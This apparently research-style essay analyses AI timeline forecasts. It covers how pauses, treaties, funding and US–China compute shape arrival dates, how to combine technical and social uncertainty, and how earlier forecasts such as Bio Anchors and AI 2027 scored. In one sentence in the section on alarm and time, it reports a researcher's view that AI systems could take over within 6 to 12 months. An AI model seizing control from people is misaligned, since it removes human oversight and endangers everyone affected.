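Amodei objects that a complete pause is both infeasible and undesirable. The first claim belongs in a forecast because it concerns what governments will do. The second is relevant only because people who share this view will lobby against a pause. Scher and colleagues want a halt, but they think one country can't achieve much alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, someone elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years.

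These estimates are for a complete stop. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could slow down without falling behind China. Its lead in research is only a few months, but it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable. This is close to the square root of 3.5, as the formula in *Agreements Have a Clock* predicts. The American lab could therefore match the Chinese lab's pace with less than a third of its own compute.

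That leaves room for a considerable but limited slowdown. Larsen and Dean's 15% cap would cut their hypothetical company's research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company had 3.5 times the research compute of its Chinese rival before the cap, it would do research about 10% more slowly than the rival afterwards. It would still have far more compute for serving customers. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and an American lab matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for other uses.

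Parrack also acknowledges that it could weaken his argument if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed. Both are social variables, so policy can change the nine-to-one ratio that holds in 2026. Under *AI 2040*, for instance, China nearly catches up in compute.

China might also slow down without any agreement. Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of more capable American models, a method called distillation, and they can steal algorithms or the models themselves. The AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and less to steal. Parrack adds that American companies could use the extra time to improve their security, and that if they don't, China could erase much of the American lead overnight.

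But China has its own researchers and chips, and it can keep copying existing American models until it catches up with them. Suppose a Chinese company is six months behind when American companies stop. If copying contributes nothing to its speed, it catches up in six months. If half its speed comes from copying and it loses that half immediately, it takes a year. Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project give these same two estimates, though neither group derived its figure this way. In both cases China then moves ahead, so less copying makes the American slowdown more effective for a time but doesn't replace an agreement.

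An agreement that made research public could even reverse the effect. Forethought worries that *AI 2040* would bring China up to the American level in algorithms, leaving China in a much stronger position if the deal collapsed. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether research would stay secret under a slowdown before deciding whether China would slow down too.

### Whether states will agree

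*Introducing Plan A* argues that China has good reasons to accept a deal. Its government has fears about AI similar to America's, and because China is behind, an enforced tie would improve its position. A tie is less attractive to the United States, which would have to give up its lead. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their own draft agreement. They judged in 2025 that neither government was concerned enough to halt AI development, though they believed this would change if leaders understood the risks.

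International support for some kind of oversight has grown since then. On 23 November 2026, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can't compel any government, so his request is weak evidence that states will agree.

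The most important governments did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

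If advanced AI depends on chips that a few countries control, the absence of the United States and China matters more than the six signatures. Even if both had signed, the text would not have required anyone to slow down. The text should raise a forecaster's estimate of the probability of a binding limit only slightly, perhaps because shared alerts could help governments recognise a common danger.

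Timing is another obstacle. If countries met Guterres's deadline and immediately began inspections with existing technology, a working agreement might exist by late 2028. If they had to wait for monitoring devices on chips, the date would be between late 2029 and 2032. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027, so on their forecast even this unusually fast diplomacy would come too late to delay it. For someone who expects HLMI in the 2040s, there is time for several negotiations to fail before one succeeds.

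A late agreement would also have to cover more. Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains AI that can automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. Running a model takes fewer chips than training it, so inspectors would have to watch many more places.

A forecaster could estimate the political part by asking how likely it is that the United States and China will both agree before 2030 to a binding limit on AI training or research, with inspections. She could answer once assuming that engineers have already demonstrated a way to check compliance and once assuming they haven't. Scher and Thiergart think good verification could itself encourage governments to negotiate, so the first probability should be higher.

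## Combining the parts when they affect each other

A forecaster who has separate estimates for the engineering, the chance of a slowdown and the length of the delay can combine them into an unconditional forecast. She lists scenarios for what society might do, making sure that exactly one of them will happen. She then gives each scenario a probability and forecasts when HLMI would arrive in it. For any date:

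chance of arrival = sum over all scenarios of (chance of the scenario × chance of arrival in that scenario)

Suppose HLMI takes two years at full speed if the engineering is easy and ten if it is hard, and that both are equally likely. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, which would add six years. If the difficulty of the engineering doesn't affect the chance of a slowdown, there are four possible worlds.

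| Engineering | Slowdown | Wait for HLMI | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | No | 2 years | 35% |
| Easy | Yes | 8 years | 15% |
| Hard | No | 10 years | 35% |
| Hard | Yes | 16 years | 15% |

HLMI arrives within five years only if the engineering is easy and nobody slows it down. The chance of that is 35%, compared with 50% if it were certain that nobody would slow it down. The average wait is 7.8 years instead of 6.

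In December 2026, Oscar built a mixture of this kind in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. Macroscopic Ventures, for which he writes, had asked a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, how likely deliberate slowing was to delay TED-AI by at least 1, 6, 12 or 24 months. The 19% in the title is the panel's combined estimate for a delay of a year or more. Oscar took the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, which assume no more slowing than in the recent past, and added delays drawn at random from the panel's estimates. This made the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later.

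That is about the average delay in the panel's forecast of eight months, which is twice the median delay of four months. The average matters more here because a few long delays can push many early arrivals past the old median. A forecaster who added the panel's median delay to the full-speed median would have understated the effect by about half.

Oscar's calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether TED-AI is one year away or twenty. He doubts this assumption, which can change the result considerably.

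### When difficulty changes the odds of a slowdown

Forecasters often compare sources of uncertainty by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the example, both engineering times are four years from their mean of six, so the variance of the engineering time is 4² = 16. The delay has a 30% chance of being six years and is otherwise zero, so its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 6² = 7.56. If the two are independent, the variances add up to 23.56, of which 68% is technical and 32% social.

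Now suppose that a slowdown has a 10% chance if the engineering is easy and a 50% chance if it is hard. The overall chance is still 30% and the average wait is still 7.8 years, but the total variance rises to 33.16 because most slowdowns now happen when the wait is already long. The extra 9.6 is twice the covariance between the engineering time and the delay, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. It can't be assigned to either source alone, since it would disappear if either the engineering or the politics became certain.

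| | Same odds of a slowdown | Slowdown likelier if hard | Slowdown likelier if easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slowdown if easy | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of a slowdown if hard | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Variance from the engineering | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Variance from the slowdown | 7.56 | 7.56 | 7.56 |
| Covariance term | 0 | 9.6 | −9.6 |
| Total variance | 23.56 | 33.16 | 13.96 |
| Chance of HLMI within 5 years | 35% | 45% | 25% |

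In the last column, the total variance is smaller than the variance from engineering alone. In this case, people slow AI down mainly when it would otherwise arrive early, so politics makes the arrival date more predictable.

The covariance term also means that no division of the variance between the two sources would satisfy everyone. If a slowdown is likelier when the engineering is hard, learning how hard the engineering is would remove 82% of the variance on average, and learning only whether there will be a slowdown would remove 61%. These add up to more than 100% because each fact is also evidence about the other. If a slowdown is likelier when the engineering is easy, the figures are 56% and 7%. An engineer and a political scientist could each use correct figures like these to argue that their own subject deserves most of the research money.

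Dependence also affects which numbers a forecaster can put into the mixture. For example, a forecaster might give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within five years at full speed, and put the chance of no slowdown at 70%. Multiplying these gives 35%, which is too low if a slowdown is more likely when the engineering is hard, because the absence of a slowdown is then evidence that the engineering is easy. If HLMI arrives within five years in 64% of the worlds without a slowdown, the right answer is 70% × 64% ≈ 45%. The formula works with any amount of dependence, as long as the forecaster uses the chance of arrival in worlds without a slowdown instead of the full-speed forecast.

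Oscar warns of the same mistake in estimates of catastrophic risk. A forecaster might combine the chance of a major slowdown with the risk of catastrophe with and without one. Oscar thinks the result would be too pessimistic, because the most dangerous worlds are also more likely to have alarming accidents that lead to a slowdown. Worlds without a slowdown are therefore somewhat safer than the forecaster would guess by imagining today's world without one.

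Even if a slowdown is equally likely whether the engineering is easy or hard, the variances can't simply be added when the slowdown reduces the speed of development instead of adding a fixed delay. Halving the speed would add two years if the engineering was easy and ten if it was hard. The average delay would still be six years, but the total variance would be 37.96 instead of 23.56.

### Time, alarm and money

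Short timelines leave less time to legislate. If a slowdown has a 5% chance of beginning each year, the chance that it begins is about 10% over two years and 40% over ten. These probabilities are close to those in the example where a slowdown is more likely if the engineering is hard, but this calculation doesn't assume that politicians know or care how hard the engineering is.

The Swift Centre's panel seems to have reasoned this way. Four forecasters put the chance that the US government would impose at least a month of delay at 25 to 30%, and four put it at 55 to 70%. Those in the lower group tended to expect TED-AI sooner. This evidence is only indirect, because it compares different people rather than one person's estimates for different timelines. People who expect AI very soon may also be more pessimistic about governments for other reasons.

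Fast progress can also frighten people into acting. Amodei cited the recent acceleration as one reason for his September proposal to slow down. Two days after the commitments that followed his essay reached the news, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collected foreign-policy specialists' assessments of AI companies' restraint. After METR estimated Anthropic's pace, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

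Oscar expects the shortage of time to matter more than the alarm. That is plausible for the next year or two, since a federal law needs either the president's support or two-thirds of both chambers of Congress. The panel thinks states are more likely to try but less able to cause long delays. Over a longer period, it is less clear which effect matters more. If AI improves very slowly, legislators have plenty of time but little reason to restrict it. A slowdown could therefore be most likely for intermediate timelines, which leave time to pass a law but are still short enough to alarm people into wanting one. A single covariance can't represent that pattern, so a forecaster should estimate the chance of a slowdown separately for several timelines.

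Progress affects funding too. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues reported that the leading AI developer's annual revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI abilities that was then rising by about 15 points a year. Revenue makes it easier to pay for chips, which make the next models more capable. But revenue also depends on how much of its computing power a company devotes to customers, so the relationship isn't purely an effect of capability. The group expected revenue growth to slow.

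A loss of interest among investors would have the opposite effect. Suppose investors keep paying if the engineering is easy but lose interest if it is hard, which adds three years. The wait is then either two or 13 years, with a variance of 30.25. The engineering contributes 16 of this, as before, the funding delay on its own contributes 2.25, and the covariance term contributes 12. Funding causes the extra three years, but a forecaster who knew how hard the engineering was could predict them exactly. She should therefore count their contribution to the variance as technical if she wants to predict the date, and as social if she wants to change it.

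Social variables affect one another as well. Lifland wants American companies to pause AI research partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If that worked, a short voluntary pause would raise the chance of a long negotiated one. Oscar suspects that forecasters underrate this possibility. The panel's members gave anywhere from a 17% to an 80% chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year delay. Multiplying those extremes by the panel's 19% chance of a one-year delay gives a 3% or a 15% chance of a delay of at least two years.

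### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can change what people do. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on using predictions to make decisions, calls such predictions "performative" and mentions voters who react to election forecasts. Axios reported that US Vice President JD Vance read the timeline forecast *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues used their November forecast to argue for an urgent pause, and if they succeed, they will have helped prevent what they forecast.

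Nobody has measured how much such forecasts change policy. Vance may have read *AI 2027* without changing his mind, and a politician who already wants to restrict AI can cite whichever forecast supports doing so. Any estimate of the effect's size is therefore a guess, but simple examples show how the effect influences which number a forecaster chooses.

Suppose she publishes the chance that HLMI will arrive within five years, and governments respond so that the chance of a slowdown equals the number she published. With the engineering times from the earlier example, the true chance is then:

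chance of arrival within five years = 0.5 × (1 − published chance)

If she publishes the full-speed figure of 50%, governments slow AI down half the time, and the true chance is 25%. If she publishes 25%, they slow it down only a quarter of the time, and the true chance is 37.5%. Her forecast matches the true chance only if she publishes about 33%.

Sometimes no single probability stays accurate once it is published. If governments slow AI down only when the published chance is above 40%, publishing 40% or less makes the true chance 50%, while publishing anything higher makes it zero. The forecaster can still publish two accurate probabilities, 50% if governments don't act and zero if they do. Governments' reactions to the forecast affect which condition comes true, but they don't make either number wrong.

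This solution works only if the reaction to the forecast changes just the chance of a slowdown. A forecast might also encourage investors to spend more or lead a rival government to start its own project. The full-speed figure of 50% would then be out of date too, and the forecaster would have to add scenarios for those reactions.

### Whether social factors matter more as AI gets closer

Before GPT-5 came out, a reader commented on Convergence Analysis's review of timelines, arguing that social and political factors should account for more of the variance as transformative AI approaches. The reader was probably Johannes Ackva, since a reply calls the commenter "Jack", which fits the forum username jackva. That user's profile lists his job as climate research lead at Founders Pledge, and Founders Pledge's *Johannes Ackva* says Ackva leads its climate work.

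Ackva assumes that scaling makes progress fairly predictable, that transformative AI may be less than ten years away, and that the public can see models improving. Under these assumptions, each new generation of models can change society's course. An impressive one might attract much more investment, while an accident might lead to strict regulation. He expects both reactions to reinforce themselves, which would make very early and very late arrival dates more likely. The review's author replied that she had so far concentrated on how much computing power transformative AI requires, and agreed that these feedbacks deserved more attention.

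The worked example can show when the argument holds. In the table, slowdowns are equally likely whether the engineering is easy or hard.

| Engineering takes | Possible slowdown | Social share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 10 years | 30% chance of 6 years | 32% |
| 1 or 3 years | 30% chance of 6 years | 88% |
| 1 or 3 years | 5% chance of 6 years | 63% |
| 1 or 3 years | 30% chance of 1 year | 17% |

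Ackva is right if the engineering becomes more certain while a long slowdown remains possible. The social share then rises from 32% to 88%, and it stays above half even if the lack of time cuts the chance of a slowdown to 5%. But it falls to 17% if the longest achievable delay is one year, which is about what Larsen and Dean estimate for their compute cap. So the argument depends more on how long a slowdown could last than on how likely it is. A treaty that held for a decade would be enough to make it true, unlike a temporary domestic rule.

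The bigger doubt is whether the engineering has become more certain. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that there is too little evidence to be sure when AI will transform the world. The events of 2026 support this. Progress at Anthropic surprised even the AI Futures Project, which had built a detailed model of it. Lifland and colleagues could not reach strong conclusions about why their model had been wrong. Their August forecasts also had long tails, and Lifland's ran past 2070.

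Such tails dominate the variance because it is calculated from squared distances from the mean. A 5% chance that the engineering takes 40 years longer than expected adds 76 to the variance, ten times as much as the slowdown in the example adds. If a forecaster takes a very late date seriously, politics therefore accounts for little of the variance.

Most readers care more about whether AI arrives in the next few years than about whether it arrives in 2050 or 2070, so it is more useful for them to ask how much a slowdown changes the chance of arrival by a deadline. In Oscar's illustration, the chance that TED-AI has not arrived by the end of 2028 is about 20% without a slowdown and 40% once slowdowns are included. Slowdowns would then account for half of the cases in which TED-AI has not arrived by that date. He concludes that work that is useful only on somewhat longer timelines is about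 twice as valuable as it would seem if slowdowns were ignored.

Ackva's argument therefore works well for people who care about the next few years and already think the engineering is nearly done, but not for those who think an essential idea may be missing.

### How climate scientists divide the uncertainty

Climate scientists have faced a similar problem for decades, because the temperature in 2080 depends on physics and on how much greenhouse gas people emit. In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, Hawkins and Sutton (2009) separated three sources of uncertainty using 45 predictions for the 21st century, one from each of 15 climate models under each of three scenarios of future emissions.

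They fitted a smooth curve to each prediction and divided the variance as follows:

- Natural variability is the variance of the year-to-year fluctuations around the curves.
- Model uncertainty is the variance between different models' curves under the same emissions, averaged over the three scenarios.
- Scenario uncertainty is the variance between the scenarios after averaging all the models in each one.

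Hawkins and Sutton gave more weight to models that had reproduced past warming well. They assumed that the three sources of uncertainty don't interact, so they could add the variances. For the next decade, natural variability accounts for 40 to 60% of the uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, disagreement between models dominates almost everywhere. Uncertainty about emissions contributes very little for about the first 30 years, but by the ninth decade it is the largest source over much of the globe.

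This division helps funders because research can reduce some kinds of uncertainty and not others. Better models and observations can narrow model uncertainty, and measuring the present state of the oceans can reduce the uncertainty from natural variability in forecasts of the next decade or so. Climate scientists can't find out what future governments will decide about emissions. Similarly, larger experiments could show how much computing power HLMI requires, but not whether Congress will restrict it.

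The social share of uncertainty grows as climate predictions extend further into the future, whereas Ackva expects it to grow as AI gets closer. According to RealClimate (2009), the share grows in climate predictions because next year's carbon dioxide level is much easier to predict than the level in 50 years, by which time economies and technologies may have changed. The climate also responds slowly, so the three emission scenarios give nearly the same temperatures until about 2025.

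The two patterns are compatible because Hawkins and Sutton predicted the temperature on a fixed date, while a timeline forecast predicts the date of a fixed event. A forecast of how capable AI will be in six months would probably also depend little on new laws, since few could take effect in time. However, AI development could respond to new laws faster than the climate could. A cap on research computing would slow a company's work on the first day, whereas the carbon dioxide already in the air would remain after a cut in emissions.

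The climate method would treat easy and hard engineering as two models, and slowdown and no slowdown as two scenarios. Every model runs under every scenario, so difficulty can't change the odds of a slowdown, and the covariance term is zero by design. Hawkins and Sutton also used the unweighted variance across scenarios, which implicitly gives them equal probabilities. In the example, this would treat the slowdown as 50% likely and give it a variance of 9, or 36% of the total. If the slowdown were 5% likely, its variance would be 1.71, or 10% of the total.

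Climate scientists disagree about whether to give emission scenarios probabilities. Supporters argue that readers who receive none will invent their own, perhaps treating an extreme scenario as being as likely as a moderate one. Opponents reply that emissions depend on choices the readers are about to make, so a government that wants advice on what to do might instead get a prediction of what it will do. Both arguments apply to AI, the first to readers like the electricity company and the second to readers like the legislator. But the forecasts given to the legislator for each scenario have to describe what a slowdown would cause.

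### What a slowdown causes

In the worked example, a slowdown always adds exactly six years, but comparing worlds with a slowdown to worlds without one can give a very different number.

| | Same odds | Slowdown likelier if hard | Slowdown likelier if easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait with a slowdown | 12 years | 14.7 years | 9.3 years |
| Average wait without one | 6 years | 4.9 years | 7.1 years |
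| Difference | 6 years | 9.8 years | 2.2 years |
| Delay the slowdown causes | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

If a slowdown is more likely when the engineering is hard, worlds with a slowdown would have reached HLMI an average of 3.8 years later anyway, so the comparison overstates the delay the slowdown causes by that amount. If the odds are reversed, the comparison understates the delay by 3.8 years. Stronger dependence in that direction can reverse the sign of the difference. If the chance of a slowdown were 90% when the engineering is easy and 10% when it is hard, HLMI would arrive 0.4 years sooner on average in worlds with a slowdown, and a legislator who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that slowing AI down makes it arrive earlier.

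Conditional prediction markets have the same problem. In such a market, people bet on an outcome, and the organisers cancel all the bets unless a stated condition comes true. Futarchy is the proposal to make decisions by comparing prices in these markets. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of two markets on Tesla's share price, one that counts only if the board fires Elon Musk and one that counts only if he stays. It argues that the prices reflect which events tend to occur together, not which events cause others.

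*Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* illustrates this with an imaginary law, the DRESS-WELL act, and sales of Crocs shoes. Traders give high sales a 10% chance if President Biden passes the act and a 5% chance if he doesn't. The act might still have no effect on sales, because he might pass it only after early signs that the shoes are selling well. Statisticians write the conditional probability as P(high sales | act) and the causal one as P(high sales | do(act)), where "do" means somebody imposes the act regardless of the circumstances. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes how a society that governed itself by such markets could choose the wrong policy because of this difference.

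Traders who believed the table's middle column would price HLMI at 14.7 years with a slowdown and 4.9 years without one. Those prices would be accurate, and anyone who bet on a gap of only six years would expect to lose money. But a legislator would be wrong to take the 9.8-year gap as the delay her law would cause. In some markets that directly guide decisions, a well-informed trader with no stake in the decision can also profit by causing a worse choice, according to a proof by Othman and Sandholm cited in *Carroll Mechanisms*.

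Choosing the policy at random would remove the problem, because a slowdown would then be equally likely however hard the engineering was. Countries can't choose an AI treaty at random, but a government might randomise a small rule, such as which companies face an extra audit.

A more practical method is to compare scenarios with and without a slowdown in which the engineering is equally hard. In the example, a slowdown adds six years whether the engineering is easy or hard, so averaging the two gives the right answer whatever the odds of a slowdown. Simulations of policy delays do this when they change a rule and keep the technical assumptions fixed. A forecasting platform could approximate this by asking for the arrival date with and without a slowdown at several measured rates of AI progress, perhaps using METR's estimates of a developer's pace.

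This comparison is only as good as the measure of difficulty. Suppose a test of progress gives the right answer about the difficulty 80% of the time, and a slowdown is more likely if the engineering is hard. Comparing only worlds with the same test result would reduce the gap from 9.8 years to about 8.6, still well above the true six years. The forecaster also has to take the measurement before the slowdown begins, because later progress would partly reflect the slowdown.

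## Scoring old forecasts part by part

Nobody can fully score a forecast of when HLMI will arrive until it does. But a forecaster who splits her calculation into terms also makes smaller predictions that reviewers can check much sooner, such as the cost of the largest training run in 2025. To find which term caused an error, a reviewer replaces one assumption with the measured value, leaves the others unchanged and recalculates the date.

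### Biological anchors after six years

Cotra's 2020 model compared the computation that transformative AI would require with the amount a developer could afford, and gave a median arrival date of about 2050. In February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared her growth rates with Epoch AI's data, using a report card that John Crox had compiled in 2025. According to the review, her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, and the error came from her assumption that algorithmic progress would be 30% a year, when it was about 200%.

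| Growth per year | Cotra | Epoch AI's data | Median if only this is corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute for training | 1.9 times | 3.6 times | 2038 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times | 2036 |
| Effective compute (both together) | 2.4 times | 10.7 times | 2032 |

(Cotra's 1.9 combines spending, which grows 1.41 times a year, with computation per dollar, which grows 1.32 times. Epoch AI's 3.6 also includes longer training runs, which she left out. The dates are rough, because they assume constant growth from 2020 and ignore her ceilings.)

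Correcting both terms moves the median 20 years earlier, from 2052 to 2032. Each term's share of that shift depends on which one the reviewer corrects first, because the second correction applies to an already shorter wait. Averaged over the two orders, algorithmic progress accounts for about 11 of the 20 years and physical compute for about 9.

That split is more even than the review suggests. According to the review, Cotra expected AI to improve by a factor of 3.6 a year, but 3.6 is Epoch AI's figure for physical compute, and her own assumptions multiply to about 2.4. Longer training runs can't explain all of the difference in physical compute. They would have had to nearly double in length every year, so a one-month run in 2020 would have become a run of more than two years by 2025.

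Cotra's rate for spending, however, applies only to the years after 2025. Until then she expected a much steeper rise, to $1 billion for a single training run in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Her forecast of the level of spending was therefore somewhat too high, but spending and hardware together grew faster than the rates she forecast for later years. This makes the nine years for physical compute less certain than the 11 for algorithms.

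Cotra based her figure for algorithms mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. She slowed this to a halving every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on something as broad as transformative AI. Without that adjustment, her median would have been about 2045. The remaining error came from the choice of task. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months, close to Epoch AI's estimate of a tripling each year.

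Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. But she entered it as a single value for each anchor instead of a range, so her doubts did not widen the final curve. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for this and called it overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical median forecast in 2026.

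This error is probably partly social. Epoch AI found that some algorithmic improvements, such as multi-query attention, which saves memory, help far more in large models than in small ones. Developers gain little from such a method until somebody pays for a large model, so spending probably caused some of the progress that the table attributes to algorithms.

The most technical term, the amount of computation required, can't be scored yet because nobody has built transformative AI. The review therefore measures Cotra's 20-year error against newer forecasts. One of these, Crox's rerun of Tom Davidson's later version of the model, gave 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but that date is also wrong if the computation requirement is wrong.

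Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* passes on a reader's objection to how Cotra estimated the gap between machine learning and the brain. Cotra relied partly on comparisons between other machines and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys. The reader, David Schneider-Joseph, objects that those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, although algorithms improve a great deal in 20 years. Even at Cotra's slow rate of 1.3 times a year, 20 years of progress reduces the computing requirement by a factor of 190.

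### What the 2022 tournament expected companies to spend

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants about several of the same quantities. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar converted the superforecasters' answers into inputs for Cotra's model. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

| | Superforecasters' median | Cotra | Later estimates |
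|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million in 2024 | $1 billion in 2025 | $50 million in 2022, $400 million by early 2025 |
| Time for that cost to double | 8.4 years | 2 to 2.5 years | Less than a year |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation a task needs | 1.6 years | 2 to 3.5 years | 9 months |

The superforecasters' spending forecast was out of date almost as soon as they made it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 cost about $50 million in 2022, though OpenAI had not yet announced the model. The longer-range forecast was even less accurate, since a cost of $35 million that doubles every 8.4 years reaches only about $300 million in 2050, and GPT-4.5 passed that figure in 2025.

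The low forecasts were low largely because many participants took the current training cost and applied a modest multiplier. Some pointed out that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years and that technology companies were cutting budgets. Cotra instead asked how much a company could raise if it believed transformative AI was within reach, and worked back from there. Her figure was too high, but by a factor of about 2.5 rather than ten.

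The superforecasters were also too pessimistic about hardware. By 2023, a dollar bought more computation than their 90% range allowed for 2024. Part of the gap arises because the question was about a chip's retail price, and large companies pay a third to a half of that. The superforecasters did better than Cotra on algorithms, although their question covered only image classification.

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090 instead of 2050. Hadshar finds that spending growth accounts for more of this difference than any other input. The requirement is the same in both versions, so the 40-year difference comes from disagreement about money and hardware.

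### Is the social part harder to predict?

Cotra's largest error was in algorithms, which are partly technical, while the superforecasters' largest error was in spending, which is social. Because the two cases differ in this way and cover the same few years of a single boom, they can't show whether technical or social variables are generally harder to predict.

A survey of 421 people by the AI Digest, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, allows a more direct comparison. Around the start of 2025, participants forecast benchmark scores, revenue and public concern for the end of that year. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

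| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

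The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, while both social forecasts were off by a factor of two or more. But about half of the revenue error may come from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave participants a figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If participants started from the $4.7 billion, they expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it actually grew 4.8-fold.

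Technical forecasts can fail badly too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reviews the questions with known answers. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and experts in the field had given 24.6%. For one of those results, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3%. The same participants overestimated climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

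So the evidence doesn't support a simple ranking, but it does show a more useful pattern within the social variables. Forecasters expected too little funding for AI and too much public concern about it. These errors could partly cancel out in a single "social" score, yet both make the predicted date too late, because forecasters who underestimate funding expect slower progress and those who overestimate public concern expect a slowdown that doesn't come. Reviewers should therefore score funding and political reaction separately.

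### How fast reality followed *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* made dated predictions about both technology and society. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), checked them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company reach a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, a pace of roughly a third.

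| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| China's AI projects, mid-2026 | The government has consolidated them | It has not |
| China's best models, mid-2026 | About six months behind | About four months behind on one index |

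In February 2026 the overall pace was about 65%. By August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. In the February grading, for example, averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. Both averages mix technical measures, such as test scores, with social ones, such as revenue, so finding the technical pace requires averaging the technical measures separately.

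The largest error was in public salience, meaning how much attention the public pays to AI. The survey chosen to measure it showed no increase, but Lifland and colleagues believe AI has become much more prominent and wonder whether they picked a bad measure. That is plausible, because people can worry about AI and still answer "inflation" if a survey asks for the country's single most important problem. But participants in the AI Digest survey also overestimated public concern, so the forecast was probably too high as well.

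Some of the technical grades are doubtful for other reasons. AI's speed-up of software research is graded as far behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters later decided that their figure for early 2025 was too high. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this grade is arguably too harsh, because AI's contribution did grow during the year. Time horizons scored 1.04 against a trajectory from the forecasters' model, but 0.66 against the curve on their published graph, which contained an error.

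A pace gives a quick way to revise a date. At a pace of 75%, the scenario's full automation of coding would move to mid-2027. This assumes a constant pace, which is hard to believe given METR's estimate of a recent doubling at Anthropic. The revision also doesn't cover the Chinese consolidation, which a government could bring about within a month or not at all.

Kokotajlo made an earlier set of predictions in a 2021 story, *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he correctly expected training runs costing over $100 million by 2023, with enough revenue to pay for them. He also predicted the American restrictions on selling chips to China, but expected them in 2024, and they came in 2022. He expected the consolidation in China too early. These errors suggest he can often tell what governments might do but not when, though two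 events are very little evidence.

### Who came closest

In October 2026 Todd scored the forecasts of several groups, along with his own, and found that mathematics was the biggest surprise. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

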